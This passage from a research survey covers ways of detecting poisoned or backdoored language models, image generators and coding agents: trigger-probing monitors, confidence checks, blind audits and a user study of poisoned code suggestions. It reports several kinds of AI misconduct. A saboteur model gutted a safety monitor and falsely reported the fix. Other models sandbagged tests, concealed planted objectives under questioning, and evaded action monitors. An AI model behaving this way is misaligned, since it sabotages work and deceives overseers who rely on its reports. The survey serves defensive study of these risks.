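1. Choose the probe. From ten harmful requests, take the one to which the model responds most consistently, which in practice means the one it refuses most reliably. One probe in the experiments asked for a program to hack into a government database.
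2. Send the probe alone ten times and store the first ten tokens of each response. The operator does this once.
3. When a request arrives, put it after the probe, send the two together, and again collect the first ten tokens of ten responses.
4. Convert each response into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, using a small separate language model.
5. Measure the distance between the old and new responses. If it exceeds a threshold, block the request.

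The distance in the last step is

D = min over all pairings π of (1/K) × Σᵢ [1 − cos(vᵢ, w_π(i))]

where K is the number of responses in each set (ten here), v and w are the vectors of the old and new responses, and π pairs each old response with a new one. The cosine is 1 for two responses with the same meaning. Suppose two refusals are at distance 0 and a refusal and a compliant answer are at distance 0.8. If the incoming request turns seven of the ten refusals into compliant answers, D is 0.56.

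The probe has to be harmful because the trigger barely changes how the model answers harmless questions. An operator who measures refusals also doesn't need to know what the attacker will ask for. Short responses work best, since a model usually refuses in its first few words and the explanation that follows only adds noise.

Yi and colleagues planted backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo by fine-tuning each on 150 examples, 50 of them poisoned. They also used the five models from a 2024 competition, reported by Rando and colleagues, that had been poisoned through human preference data. BEAT's average ROC-AUC was 0.996, and it detected every triggered prompt at a false positive rate of 5%. When the trigger was a sentence structure, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.937, probably because attaching the request to another sentence partly disturbs the structure. Using three probes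 raised the ROC-AUC to 0.965. Reducing the poisoned examples from 50 to ten weakened the backdoor, but BEAT's ROC-AUC stayed above 0.99.

BEAT needs only text, and it generates ten extra responses of ten tokens each for every request. For Airbnb's 80,000 daily exchanges, that comes to 800,000 short responses. An operator that runs the model on its own servers could handle this load. An operator that rents the model through an API would be sending its provider 800,000 requests a day that contain a hacking question, and would need the provider's agreement first.

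BEAT helps an end user much less, because the person who sends the trigger in this kind of attack wants the harmful answer. The monitor protects the operator and the public from that user. BEAT should also miss a backdoor that inserts flawed code or recommends a brand, because neither payload affects refusals. BEAT puts its probe at the start of the message, so an attacker who knows this could try to train a backdoor that responds only when the trigger comes first.

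The monitor also detects jailbreaks, with an average ROC-AUC above 0.96. This makes it more useful to an operator, who wants to block both, but an alarm doesn't show that anyone poisoned the model.

### Answers that are too predictable

ConfGuard, a monitor by Wang and colleagues, checks only the output, as the model writes it. It flags an answer as soon as ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%.

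The reason this might work is repetition. If an attacker poisons a share λ of a fine-tuning set D and the training passes over the set E times, the model trains on the payload

|D| × E × λ

times. With 10,000 examples, three passes and 10% poison, this is 3,000 times, compared with three for each clean example. The model memorises the payload so thoroughly that once it starts writing it, every following token is nearly certain. Ordinary sentences contain points at which several words could come next, and a single token below 99% resets the count to zero.

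The tests covered three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three datasets and five triggers: a rare word, a sentence structure, and the styles of the Bible, Shakespeare and poetry. The main payload was a command that downloads and runs a script. Recall, averaged over the triggers, was between 94% and nearly 100% in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Checking the probabilities added 0.02 seconds to an answer that took 5.42 seconds, whereas ONION doubled the time.

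The false positive rate was less impressive, averaging 1.4% for Qwen2.5-7B on one set of common-sense questions but 18.6% on another. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had trained on the second set or similar data, which would make it unusually confident in its answers. An operator can't easily predict where this will happen. The best length for the run of tokens also varied. It was about nine on one dataset and 14 on the other two.

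Longer answers probably also raise more false alarms. Suppose half of all tokens in ordinary text have a probability above 99%, independently of each other. An answer of 50 tokens, the maximum in these tests, has about a 2% chance of containing ten such tokens in a row, and an answer of 500 tokens has about a 21% chance. The false alarm rate for real text is likely to be higher, because predictable tokens come in clusters, as in a licence notice or a quotation from the user's own document.

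ConfGuard needs only the probability of the most likely token at each step, which is less than BAIT requires. Users can run it themselves, as Wang and colleagues propose, only if they reach the model through an API that reports these probabilities. Like BAIT, it detects only payloads with fixed wording, so it would miss most biased recommendations. It would probably also miss the random gibberish that Souly and colleagues used, though readers would notice that without a monitor. To catch payloads that vary, an operator needs an independent check of the content, such as comparing medical answers with a knowledge base.

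Another possible check is to compare the suspect model with a clean one. CleanGen compares the probabilities the two models give each token and replaces tokens on which they differ sharply. When Wang and colleagues turned it into a detector for their poisoned Llama model, its recall averaged 71% to 94%, but on one dataset it also flagged 54% of the harmless prompts. They think the clean model differed too much from the poisoned one in size and training. An operator who could obtain a closely matched clean model would probably use it instead of the suspect one.

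### Comparing an image with its prompt

People who use image generators can notice wrong outputs more easily, because the prompt specifies much of what the image should contain. If someone asks for a dog with an umbrella and repeatedly gets a cat with an umbrella, they can see that something is wrong. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) automated this comparison for models whose internals the tester cannot inspect.

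First, a language model lists the objects that the prompt mentions, and a second model that can interpret images lists the objects in the picture. The second model does this several times, and BlackMirror keeps only the objects that appear in at least half of its lists. Any object that is in only the prompt or only the picture is suspicious.

Most mismatches are not caused by poisoning, since image generators often add objects, such as trees, that the prompt didn't mention. BlackMirror therefore rewrites the prompt, leaving out some of the objects that the generator drew correctly. These are unlikely to be the trigger, so the trigger should remain in the new prompt. BlackMirror generates five pictures in this way and uses the second model to check each for the suspicious object. A payload should appear in nearly every picture, while an object added by accident should appear in only some.

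Li and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with eight attacks, which replaced objects, inserted patches, changed the style or returned one fixed picture. Half of the prompts contained a trigger. Recall averaged 95% and the false positive rate averaged 15%, ranging from 0% to 28% across attacks. Without the second stage, the false positive rate was 93%. An earlier method, which flags prompts whose pictures all look alike, had 80% recall and a 49% false positive rate. The earlier method works well when a backdoor returns a fixed picture, but it often misses a backdoor that changes one object and lets the rest of the scene vary.

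Users can do the second stage by hand. They can keep the words they suspect, change the rest of the prompt, and generate five more pictures. A mismatch that persists is worth reporting, although it may come from ordinary patterns in a clean model's training data. For example, a generator trained on wedding photographs may put flowers in every picture of a wedding.

The method is hard to apply to advice because a user who asks which car to buy, unlike one who asks for a picture of a dog, leaves the model to decide what the answer should contain.

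### Comparing an answer with its reasoning

A model's answer can be checked against its own reasoning when the question has a definite answer. *Chain-of-Scrutiny* (2024) proposes such a check, based on the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut from trigger to answer. In a multiple-choice test, for example, the trigger may make the model choose option C whatever the question. The prompt includes a few worked examples that encourage the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. If the reasoning leads to B but the model answers C, the input may contain a trigger.

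The worked examples show only normal reasoning and don't mention attacks, so the user doesn't have to guess what the trigger is. The method uses only text, and a user can read both the reasoning and the answer it is compared with. In this respect, it is the most accessible monitor in this section. But it depends on the payload contradicting the reasoning, and a biased car recommendation might not.

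This check also depends on the written reasoning at least partly reflecting how the model reached its answer. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The finding concerned oversight in general, and how far it weakens this check is unknown. But if a model can work out an answer without writing down the steps, a tidy explanation next to a wrong or slanted answer is less reassuring than it would have been in 2024.

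### Testing whether the model has changed

An operator can also monitor a model over time. The simplest way is to send the same prompts every week and compare the answers with earlier ones. Because a model's wording varies from one attempt to the next, the operator needs several answers to each prompt and a statistical test to tell a real change from chance.

Suppose the operator has 100 answers to a prompt from January and 100 from June, and some score for how similar two answers are. One suitable measure of change is

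T = S(January, January) + S(June, June) − 2 × S(January, June)

where S is the average similarity between pairs of answers from the two batches. If the same model produced both batches, answers from different months resemble each other as much as answers from the same month, and T is close to zero. To find out how large T could get by chance, the operator mixes the 200 answers, splits them at random into two new batches, recalculates T, and repeats this 999 times. If only nine of the random splits give a value at least as large as the real one, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. An operator who runs such a test daily with a 1% threshold should expect three or four false alarms a year.

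The same test can check a model's identity. Many companies host open-weight models, and their customers can't see which files the host has loaded. If the original developer has published the weights, a customer can run their own copy, collect answers from both, and calculate T. This could reveal that the host has substituted a tampered version, but it can't detect poisoning from the developer's own training data, because both copies would have it.

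Weekly tests have the same limitation. If the model was already poisoned when the operator stored the first answers, the poison is part of the baseline and the tests show no change. If a later update adds a backdoor, the fixed prompts are unlikely to contain its trigger. The update may still cause small, detectable shifts in ordinary answers, but so can a harmless update, a new hidden instruction from the provider, or a switch to a compressed version of the model that costs less to run. A detected shift therefore gives the operator a reason to investigate but very little information about the cause.

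The method is even weaker for a single user. Someone who saves ten answers in January and asks the same questions again in June will notice if the model has started producing gibberish, but they would still need thousands of answers to notice a new, slight bias towards one brand.

### What an agent's logs record

Agents leave more evidence than chatbots, because their payload can be an action on a computer. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report on coding agents, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can let attackers run code on a victim's machine. The operating system can record the programs that the agent starts, whatever the trigger was and however innocently the agent explains its work.

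In logs from the command-line agent that Hu and colleagues backdoored, the attack would appear as a command that contacts an unfamiliar server, downloads a script and runs it. A security team can write a rule that flags such commands without knowing which file path triggers the backdoor. The rule will also flag legitimate work, because developers install many tools with the same kind of command, so the team will need a list of approved servers.

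Applying such rules first requires knowing which programs are agents. In October 2026, Microsoft began telling companies to treat AI agents as insiders, because companies trust them with access that is often too broad. According to KIberblick's *Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft's Defender security software can identify 60 agents that run on people's own machines, including the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI.

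The cause is much harder to identify from the logs. For about 11 hours on October 29, 2026, the add-on store in the code editor Cursor offered a doctored copy of the Claude Code add-on that tried to give an outsider permanent login access to each developer's computer. Focused Hunts' *Tampered Claude Code Extension in the Cursor Marketplace Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) advises companies to look for evidence in records of new processes, changed files, scheduled tasks and outgoing connections. Someone had tampered with the software around the model, not poisoned its training data, but a poisoned model that planted the same login could leave much the same records. Malicious instructions on a web page that the agent had read could have a similar effect.

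An operator who has kept the full conversation can replay it on a clean machine, without the add-on or the web page, to narrow down the cause. If the model issues the command again, the cause is more likely to be in the model or the remaining prompt, and the operator can remove parts of the prompt to find the trigger. One replay is not enough, because a model that issues the malicious command in 10% of tries will probably not issue it in a single replay. Over 32 tries, the number Hu and colleagues used, it has a 97% chance of issuing the command at least once.

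Developers who run an agent on their own computers are end users, but they have access to these logs and can often read each command before approving it. They therefore have a better chance of catching a malicious command than almost any chat user has of catching a biased answer. They have less protection against a backdoor that writes subtly insecure code, because coding agents routinely save files. Monitoring actions alone can also fail against capable models. The UK AI Security Institute found that recent models, when told to escape from weak simulated test environments, more often got past a monitor that had access only to their actions.

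### Ten triggers in a million requests

Laboratory tests usually put triggers in a third or half of the prompts. Triggers may be extremely rare in a deployed service, which would lower a monitor's precision, just as a scanner's precision is lower when poisoning is rare.

Suppose ten of a million requests contain a trigger, and a monitor has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It catches nine or ten of the triggered requests but also flags about 10,000 of the others, so only about one alarm in 1,050 is correct. If a reviewer spends a minute on each alarm, checking them all takes more than four working weeks.

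The table shows the same calculation for the rates from the experiments, assuming each monitor received a million prompts like those in its own test.

| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 95% | 1% | 9 or 10 | 10,000 |
| BEAT, at the reported threshold | 100% | 5% | 10 | 50,000 |
| ConfGuard, lowest average false positive rate | 99.7% | 1.4% | 10 | 14,000 |
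| ConfGuard, highest average false positive rate | 94.1% | 18.6% | 9 | 186,000 |
| BlackMirror | 95.4% | 15.1% | 9 or 10 | 151,000 |

BEAT's operator could choose a stricter threshold, but for half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 105,000. Confirming a rate that low would take more than 300,000 harmless requests without a false alarm, but Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on a few hundred prompts at a time.

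Combining monitors helps if they make different mistakes. Two independent monitors with the rates in the worked example would both flag nine of the ten triggered requests and only about 100 harmless ones, so one alarm in 12 would be correct. In practice, the same unusual prompts may cause errors in both. An operator can also reduce the work each alarm creates, for instance by automatically sending flagged requests to a different model instead of a reviewer.

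Operators have another advantage because they can compare alarms. The 10,000 harmless requests were probably flagged for many unrelated reasons. If nine of the other flagged requests share a strange phrase that appears nowhere else in the logs, a simple search for repeated text could find it. An attacker who uses each trigger only once would avoid this.

A person who sends 20 prompts a day and runs the same monitor would get a false alarm every five days. If ten in every million prompts contained a trigger, they would encounter one about every 14 years, after roughly 1,000 false alarms, and would have started ignoring the alarms long before then.

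But the average is misleading for the people an attacker has targeted. If a trigger such as a company's name appeared in 10% of one employee's prompts, the monitor would raise about 95 correct alarms and nine false ones per 1,000 prompts. The employee wouldn't know in advance that they were a target, but they would get ten times as many alarms as the monitor normally produces.

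## Blind audits of models with planted behaviour

In a blind audit, one group of researchers trains a model to misbehave in a particular way, and a second group investigates the model without knowing the behaviour. The first group then compares the second group's report with the behaviour it planted. Jane Street's contest was a public version of this exercise.

Blind audits are the closest controlled test of whether people can detect poisoning from a model's behaviour. In most of the experiments described so far, the testers planted the backdoor themselves and knew the trigger, the payload or at least what kind of payload to look for. A blind auditor, like a user, first has to suspect the right thing. Unlike with most deployed chatbots, however, somebody knows the correct answer and can check the auditor's findings against it.

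Unlike most users, auditors are skilled, spend hours or days on one model, can send it thousands of prompts, and know that something may be wrong. If they can't find a behaviour by querying the model, a user who goes looking for it probably won't either, so their results give a rough upper bound on what users can detect. The bound is rough because a user may accidentally use a trigger that no auditor thought to try, as Anthropic's employees would with Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor.

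### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective. To create it, they wrote fictional documents about reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The documents described 52 biases attributed to an invented Oxford study. For example, reward models supposedly favoured recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate, and penalised advice to see a doctor.

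After the model had learned these "facts", the researchers trained it to exploit 47 of the biases. It then also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly. They also trained it to hide this objective when questioned.

The teams had to explain why the model ended poems with verses about the poem itself, and list any other behaviours with the same cause. To pass, a team had to name the cause and at least 90% of the biases. Three teams had the weights and a large sample of the training data, in which one text sequence in 10,000 came from the fictional documents. The fourth team could only query the model through an API.

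| Team | What it used | Result | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal features and training data | Found the cause | 1.5 |
| 2 | Internal features, queries and training data | Found the cause | 31 |
| 3 | Queries and training data | Found the cause | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | Did not find the cause | More than 70 |

Team 4 never explained the poems correctly and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours, which is at most seven if all 52 count. It noticed that something was off but failed at attribution. When the team asked the model to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10, the average answer was 8.5.

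Team 3 had the model's weights but only queried the model, and it still succeeded. The team wrote the start of an answer, phrased as the model's private planning ("As I plan my response, I should remember not to mention"), and let the model finish the sentence hundreds of times. The completions repeatedly mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for these terms when another search, for two fictional names, turned up one of the documents. Marks and colleagues regard the names as an artefact of the experiment and think the team would have succeeded moments later by following the first lead.

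They are also confident that the task was possible without the data. An auditor who has heard of the Oxford study can ask the model about it and get a detailed description of the biases. Queries could therefore reveal the answer, but an auditor still has to recognise the clue. Team 3 sampled the model with an empty prompt and got several long texts that briefly mentioned the biases, but nobody on the team noticed. Two teams spent time on the model's statements that the year was 2025, and some looked for coded messages in the atomic numbers and populations that it kept adding to its answers.

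With the training data, a team could check a lead like the Oxford study in minutes. Team 4, which didn't have the data, couldn't rule out that someone had trained the model directly on each odd habit. The other teams could see that a few of the habits, including the verses about the poem, never appeared in the sample conversations.

But the data also made the game easier than a real audit, because the fictional documents stated the cause outright. Marks and colleagues later searched the data, without using the suspect model, for text similar in meaning to "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors". One of the documents came 20th in the results. The three successes are therefore weak evidence about what a model's behaviour can reveal. The query-only failure is more relevant to users, although it comes from a single team.

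### Getting past a model's silence

Team 3 used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. This can work on a secretive model because it tends to continue the text plausibly even when it would have refused to answer the question. With Team 3's opening, 11% of the continuations mentioned reward models or the training method that uses them, and another 16% described specific planted behaviours.

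Marks and colleagues tried two other techniques after the game. One makes the model write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. The other gives it ordinary text to complete, such as a sentence saying that "the assistant" behaves strangely because of some root cause. Both are based on the idea that training a model not to confess mainly affects what it writes as the assistant. Information about the biases appeared in the simulated user's messages in 1.2% of conversations and in 11.4% of text completions. At these rates, an auditor would need about 245 conversations or 25 text completions for a 95% chance of seeing such information at least once.

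These techniques may fail against a model with better training in secrecy. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and trained it more thoroughly not to confess. An automated interrogator then got almost no confessions, even when it could use prefilling or was given the secret in advance. The other two techniques, tried 100 times each, also essentially failed. This is weak evidence against the simulated user, since a technique that works 1.2% of the time would produce nothing in 100 attempts about 30% of the time. It is stronger evidence against text completion, which would have produced about 11 revelations at its earlier success rate.

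Most users can't try any of these three techniques, because chat windows don't let them write the model's side of a conversation. Even APIs have become more restrictive. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a documentation page from 2025, recommends prefilling for controlling an answer's format. But a Databricks service that hosts the later Claude Opus 4.7 rejects prefilled requests, according to cormierjohn's *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, a post on the company's forum. Someone who has downloaded a model can use all three techniques.

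### 56 models and ten guesses

Human audits are expensive, and people can't repeat one once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could start afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, made-up citations about AI safety, scepticism about AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models.

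The investigator wrote 25,000 tokens while questioning a model, then listed ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged at least one guess correct. The investigator had 16 runs on each model with each set of tools, or 896 runs per set. In every run, it could chat with the model and set the system prompt.

| Tools added to plain chat | Successful runs |
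|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the second model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

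The three best tools needed only queries, and every tool that read or altered the model's internals did worse. But the query techniques helped only when a second model wrote many different prompts for them and returned all the results. When the investigator had to run text completion itself, it never tried it in two-thirds of runs. The advantage seems to come partly from persistent prompting, which a person sending 20 prompts a day can't easily match.

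Allowing ten guesses makes the test generous. If each successful list contained one correct guess, about 3.6% of guesses were right with plain chat and 5.8% with the best tool. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none.

Plain chat reliably revealed behaviours that appear in nearly every answer, such as flattery and self-promotion. It also revealed the concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. It worked much less well for behaviours that depend on the situation. It succeeded in only 17 of 64 runs when the model tended to agree with users who are wrong, and in one of 16 runs on one version of the model that was sceptical of AI regulation. A user who never discusses AI legislation would have no chance of noticing that scepticism, and one who does could easily take it for a reasonable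 opinion.

One planted behaviour works much like a backdoor, because the model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Plain chat rarely exposed this. When the investigator had the model write users' messages, some of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then made the same claim itself, noticed the difference, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Models also sometimes wrote their own triggers in Hasan and Hossain's self-feeding chains.

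The investigator sometimes found the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model grew more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation, and the summaries of its test conversations said so directly, but the investigator mistook this for sycophancy. Some other failures may have occurred because the models rarely showed their planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a comparison of 13 AuditBench models with the original Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to produce it and clearly more often than the original. However, the main results come from the Llama models, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that these showed their planted behaviours more often than the original Llama did.

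### How planting and secrecy training change the result

Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour in half of the AuditBench models by training them on 40,000 documents describing it, much as Marks and colleagues had done. They trained the other half on sample conversations in which the assistant demonstrated the behaviour. The documents taught the models facts about themselves that they could later repeat. When they released the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that, before any training against confession, the models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for those trained on conversations.

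They then trained the model not to confess, using two methods. The weaker method showed it examples of answers that kept the secret. The stronger method also penalised answers that gave the secret away, and reduced the confession rates to about 2% and 1%.

Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models with document training and the weaker secrecy training, but in only 22.2% on models with conversation training and the stronger secrecy training. Text completion with a second model succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse than plain chat.

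Most of the poisoning attacks in the earlier sections planted examples of the behaviour, not documents about the model, so they are probably closer to the harder half of the benchmark. But someone who posts comments on web pages can't easily train a model not to confess to the behaviour, unlike an attacker who controls the fine-tuning.

Query-based tools' lead over internal ones may also be temporary. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a better way of steering a model's internal activity towards honesty. With it, an investigator identified 83% to 91% of the behaviours in the models trained on documents, about the same as with text completion. Without steering, the figure was 42% to 44%.

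Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, made secretive models easier to question by copying them. To make each copy, they trained the original Llama model on a suspect model's answers to ordinary chat questions. The copy seemed to pick up knowledge of the hidden behaviour more readily than the habit of concealing it. They then asked each model what made it different or what it was hiding, and gave a blind AI auditor random draws of three answers. The auditor named at least the topic of the behaviour in 38% of draws from the suspect models and 78% from the copies.

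An operator could attempt this without seeing the suspect model's weights, but the main version of the method used 32,000 training examples and the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step. The gain was much smaller when the copy started from a different base model, and the method barely applies to models with the stronger secrecy training.

A model's confession to a hidden goal isn't proof that one was planted either. When pressed to name a hidden goal, the original Llama model often made one up. In 9% of its answers, it named making users emotionally attached, which was one of the planted behaviours.

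### Saboteurs that did not hide

Auditors got their best result on models that had not been trained to be secretive. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's own auditing process on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had trained three to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and the other two were benign.

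Petri held about 2,100 test conversations based on roughly 700 starting instructions, then scored and summarised the results. Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to classify the models. He classified all five correctly and was more than 97% confident that the saboteurs were trying to harm the company. In one conversation, a user asked a model to fix a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The model made the monitor's detection functions return empty results and reported that the problem was fixed.

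Petri's overall scores and report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but averaging the scores hid the evidence. If 20 of 2,000 conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.08, which looks no different from a benign model's. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores. An operator who searches logs for signs of poisoning should probably do the same, since a rare payload will hardly affect any average.

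The benign models in this test were more erratic than Anthropic's released models, which made the sabotaging models harder to identify. In other respects the test was easy. The auditors worked at the company that the models were trained to harm, so they naturally tested the models on its work. The sabotage also spread to some unrelated coding tasks, although two of the sabotaging models produced blatant sabotage in less than 1% of responses to ordinary coding users. Even at a rate of 1%, an outside developer would need about 300 responses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and would have to recognise it as more than a mistake.

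### Suspicion of harmless models

An auditor who expects to find a problem may see one in a clean model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by including harmless models with odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning. The auditors had to decide which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. Two of them did so unless the prompt contained a particular password or format.

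The auditors spent 160 person-hours, relying mainly on prompting and reading transcripts, although they also had some access to the models' internals. They classified one of the five models correctly. They gave all three harmless models a more than 90% chance of underperforming on purpose, and were confident that only one model was fit for use, but that model was one of the two underperforming on purpose. Random guessing would have classified 2.5 models correctly on average. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models, they had two right.

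This payload is particularly hard to recognise because a deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest mistake, as does a subtle flaw in code or a poor recommendation. Querying had mostly worked in an earlier practice round with simpler models, so the result also reflects how hard the other team tried to win.

More capable AI auditors still raise false alarms. In November 2026, Liu and Yang had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audit small models that predict how stroke patients will fare (*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, 2026). They had planted a flaw in 24 of the models, such as predicting a lower risk for drowsy patients than for alert ones. Astra could only query the models, but it found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, typically in about 15 minutes. It also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models, and its lists of problems were longer for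 clean models, averaging 17 compared with 10 for flawed ones.

When Astra found a planted flaw, it almost always listed that flaw first. The ranking alone does not show that a flaw was planted, because Astra also listed problems for clean models. The first problem on those lists passed a later check in six runs and could not be found in the model at all in 11.

These models were also far easier to search than a chatbot. Each had 25 inputs, most of them yes-or-no questions about the patient, and Astra could write code to query the models in bulk. The prompt described the kinds of problem to look for. Even the rarest flaw changed the predictions for about 1% of patients, and a short script that Liu and Yang wrote to search for the flaws found all 24.

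### A narrow loyalty

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* comes closer to the case that should worry users most, in which the planted behaviour appears only in rare circumstances. The researchers trained Qwen models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views favouring that politician. The models did so in about 70% of conversations that met this condition and behaved normally in nearly all others.

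The researchers then tried five query techniques, including direct questions, prefilling and having the model write both sides of a conversation. They varied how much the auditor knew. The auditor detected nothing when it knew only that models can have secret loyalties, or when it also knew what kind of conversation activated the behaviour but not which politician it favoured. When the auditor knew the politician, the best technique worked in five of 30 attempts (17%). When harmless conversations made up most of the training data, no technique worked in more than one of 30 attempts.

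Petri did no better without this information. When told both the politician and the activating condition, it elicited the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before any loyalty training, so an auditor without a clean reference model could have wrongly concluded that this loyalty was planted.

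An auditor who tried every combination of 100 politicians and 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each, would need 100,000 conversations. Reading the training data was much easier. When poison made up one-eighth of the data, another language model rated 100 random samples for how concerning they were, and five of the seven with the highest rating were poisoned. Ordinary users can't read the training data, and the few who encounter the planted behaviour are people whose extreme views the model supports, so they may see nothing wrong with its answers.

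A conditional behaviour is much easier to identify when an auditor has examples of outputs both with and without the condition. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes a model that writes insecure code when it infers that it is working alongside other AI agents. A blind AI auditor received 36 unlabelled outputs from both single-agent and multi-agent tasks. It identified the condition in nine of ten runs and never reported it for a clean model. When asked only whether a model had any hidden policy, the auditor gave too many false positives for its verdicts to be useful.

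Of these audits, only Jane Street's contest involved misbehaviour that required an arbitrary secret phrase to trigger it. With such a trigger, a sample of 36 outputs would almost certainly contain only normal behaviour, so the auditor would have no difference to explain.

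## What people notice in ordinary use and standard tests

Most people who use an AI model aren't looking for planted behaviour, which even skilled auditors often failed to find. They want working code, a medical fact or a recommendation, and they notice a problem only if the answer seems wrong or something goes wrong when they act on it.

Some payloads are much easier to notice than others. A programmer sees an error message as soon as code crashes, but may never have a reason to recheck code that runs and contains a security hole. A patient who doesn't know the subject can't tell a plausible false claim from a true one, and a shopper doesn't see a product that an assistant leaves out.

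### Code that works but isn't secure

The most direct test of whether users notice poisoning is *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave 20 professional developers a coding assistant without telling them it was poisoned, and had ten others work without AI. The developers came from three companies and averaged ten years of programming experience, and 12 of the 30 worked mainly in cybersecurity. Half of those with an assistant used a generation tool, which writes a block of code from an English description. The other half used a completion tool, which suggests how to continue code the developer has begun.

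Both tools ran on CodeGen, a 6.1-billion-parameter model that Oh and colleagues had fine-tuned on insecure examples. The triggers were ordinary terms that the tasks called for, such as "sql query", so developers could set off the backdoor in the normal course of their work. There were three tasks:

- *Encrypting social security numbers.* The assistant suggested a fixed key, which anyone who reads the code can copy, and a weak encryption mode that leaves repeated patterns visible.
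- *Looking up students in a database.* The suggested query allowed SQL injection, in which an outsider types text that the database then runs as a command.
- *Finding a website's numerical address.* The suggested code used a setting that can let an outsider run commands on the computer itself.

The table shows how many developers wrote code with each flaw. The numbers in brackets show how many took the flaw from the assistant's suggestion. One developer without a tool didn't complete the encryption task.

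| Flaw | No AI tool | Completion tool | Generation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 4 of 9 | 8 of 10 (4) | 10 of 10 (9) |
| Weak encryption mode | 1 of 9 | 3 of 10 (3) | 8 of 10 (8) |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 (9) |
| Command injection | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 (3) | 7 of 10 (7) |

All ten developers using the generation tool accepted at least one poisoned suggestion, as did seven of the ten using the completion tool. The developers mainly checked whether their programs did what the tasks asked, and all of the programs did. Those using the generation tool typically skimmed the suggested code, ran it, and submitted it if the output was right. Four of them weren't confident that they understood the code.

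The completion group did better largely because most of its members started by searching the web for an example, and pasting in a complete example didn't activate the assistant. Their lower acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence that they recognised bad suggestions. One of them had already chosen a secure encryption mode, but while trying to fix an unrelated error, he accepted the assistant's suggestion of the weak mode without question.

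Experience in security didn't reliably help. Three of the four security specialists with the completion tool used the weak encryption mode, while none of the six other developers did. In interviews afterwards, most specialists knew about the general security problems but said they had concentrated on getting the programs to work in the time available. These groups are too small to show that specialists do worse.

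A few developers were more careful. One wrote her own code for the address task because she had found that seeing the tool's answer first kept her from considering alternatives. Another added protection against both kinds of injection and got safer code from the assistant by repeatedly asking for it. A third rejected some suggestions, but because he doubted that the tool's code would work.

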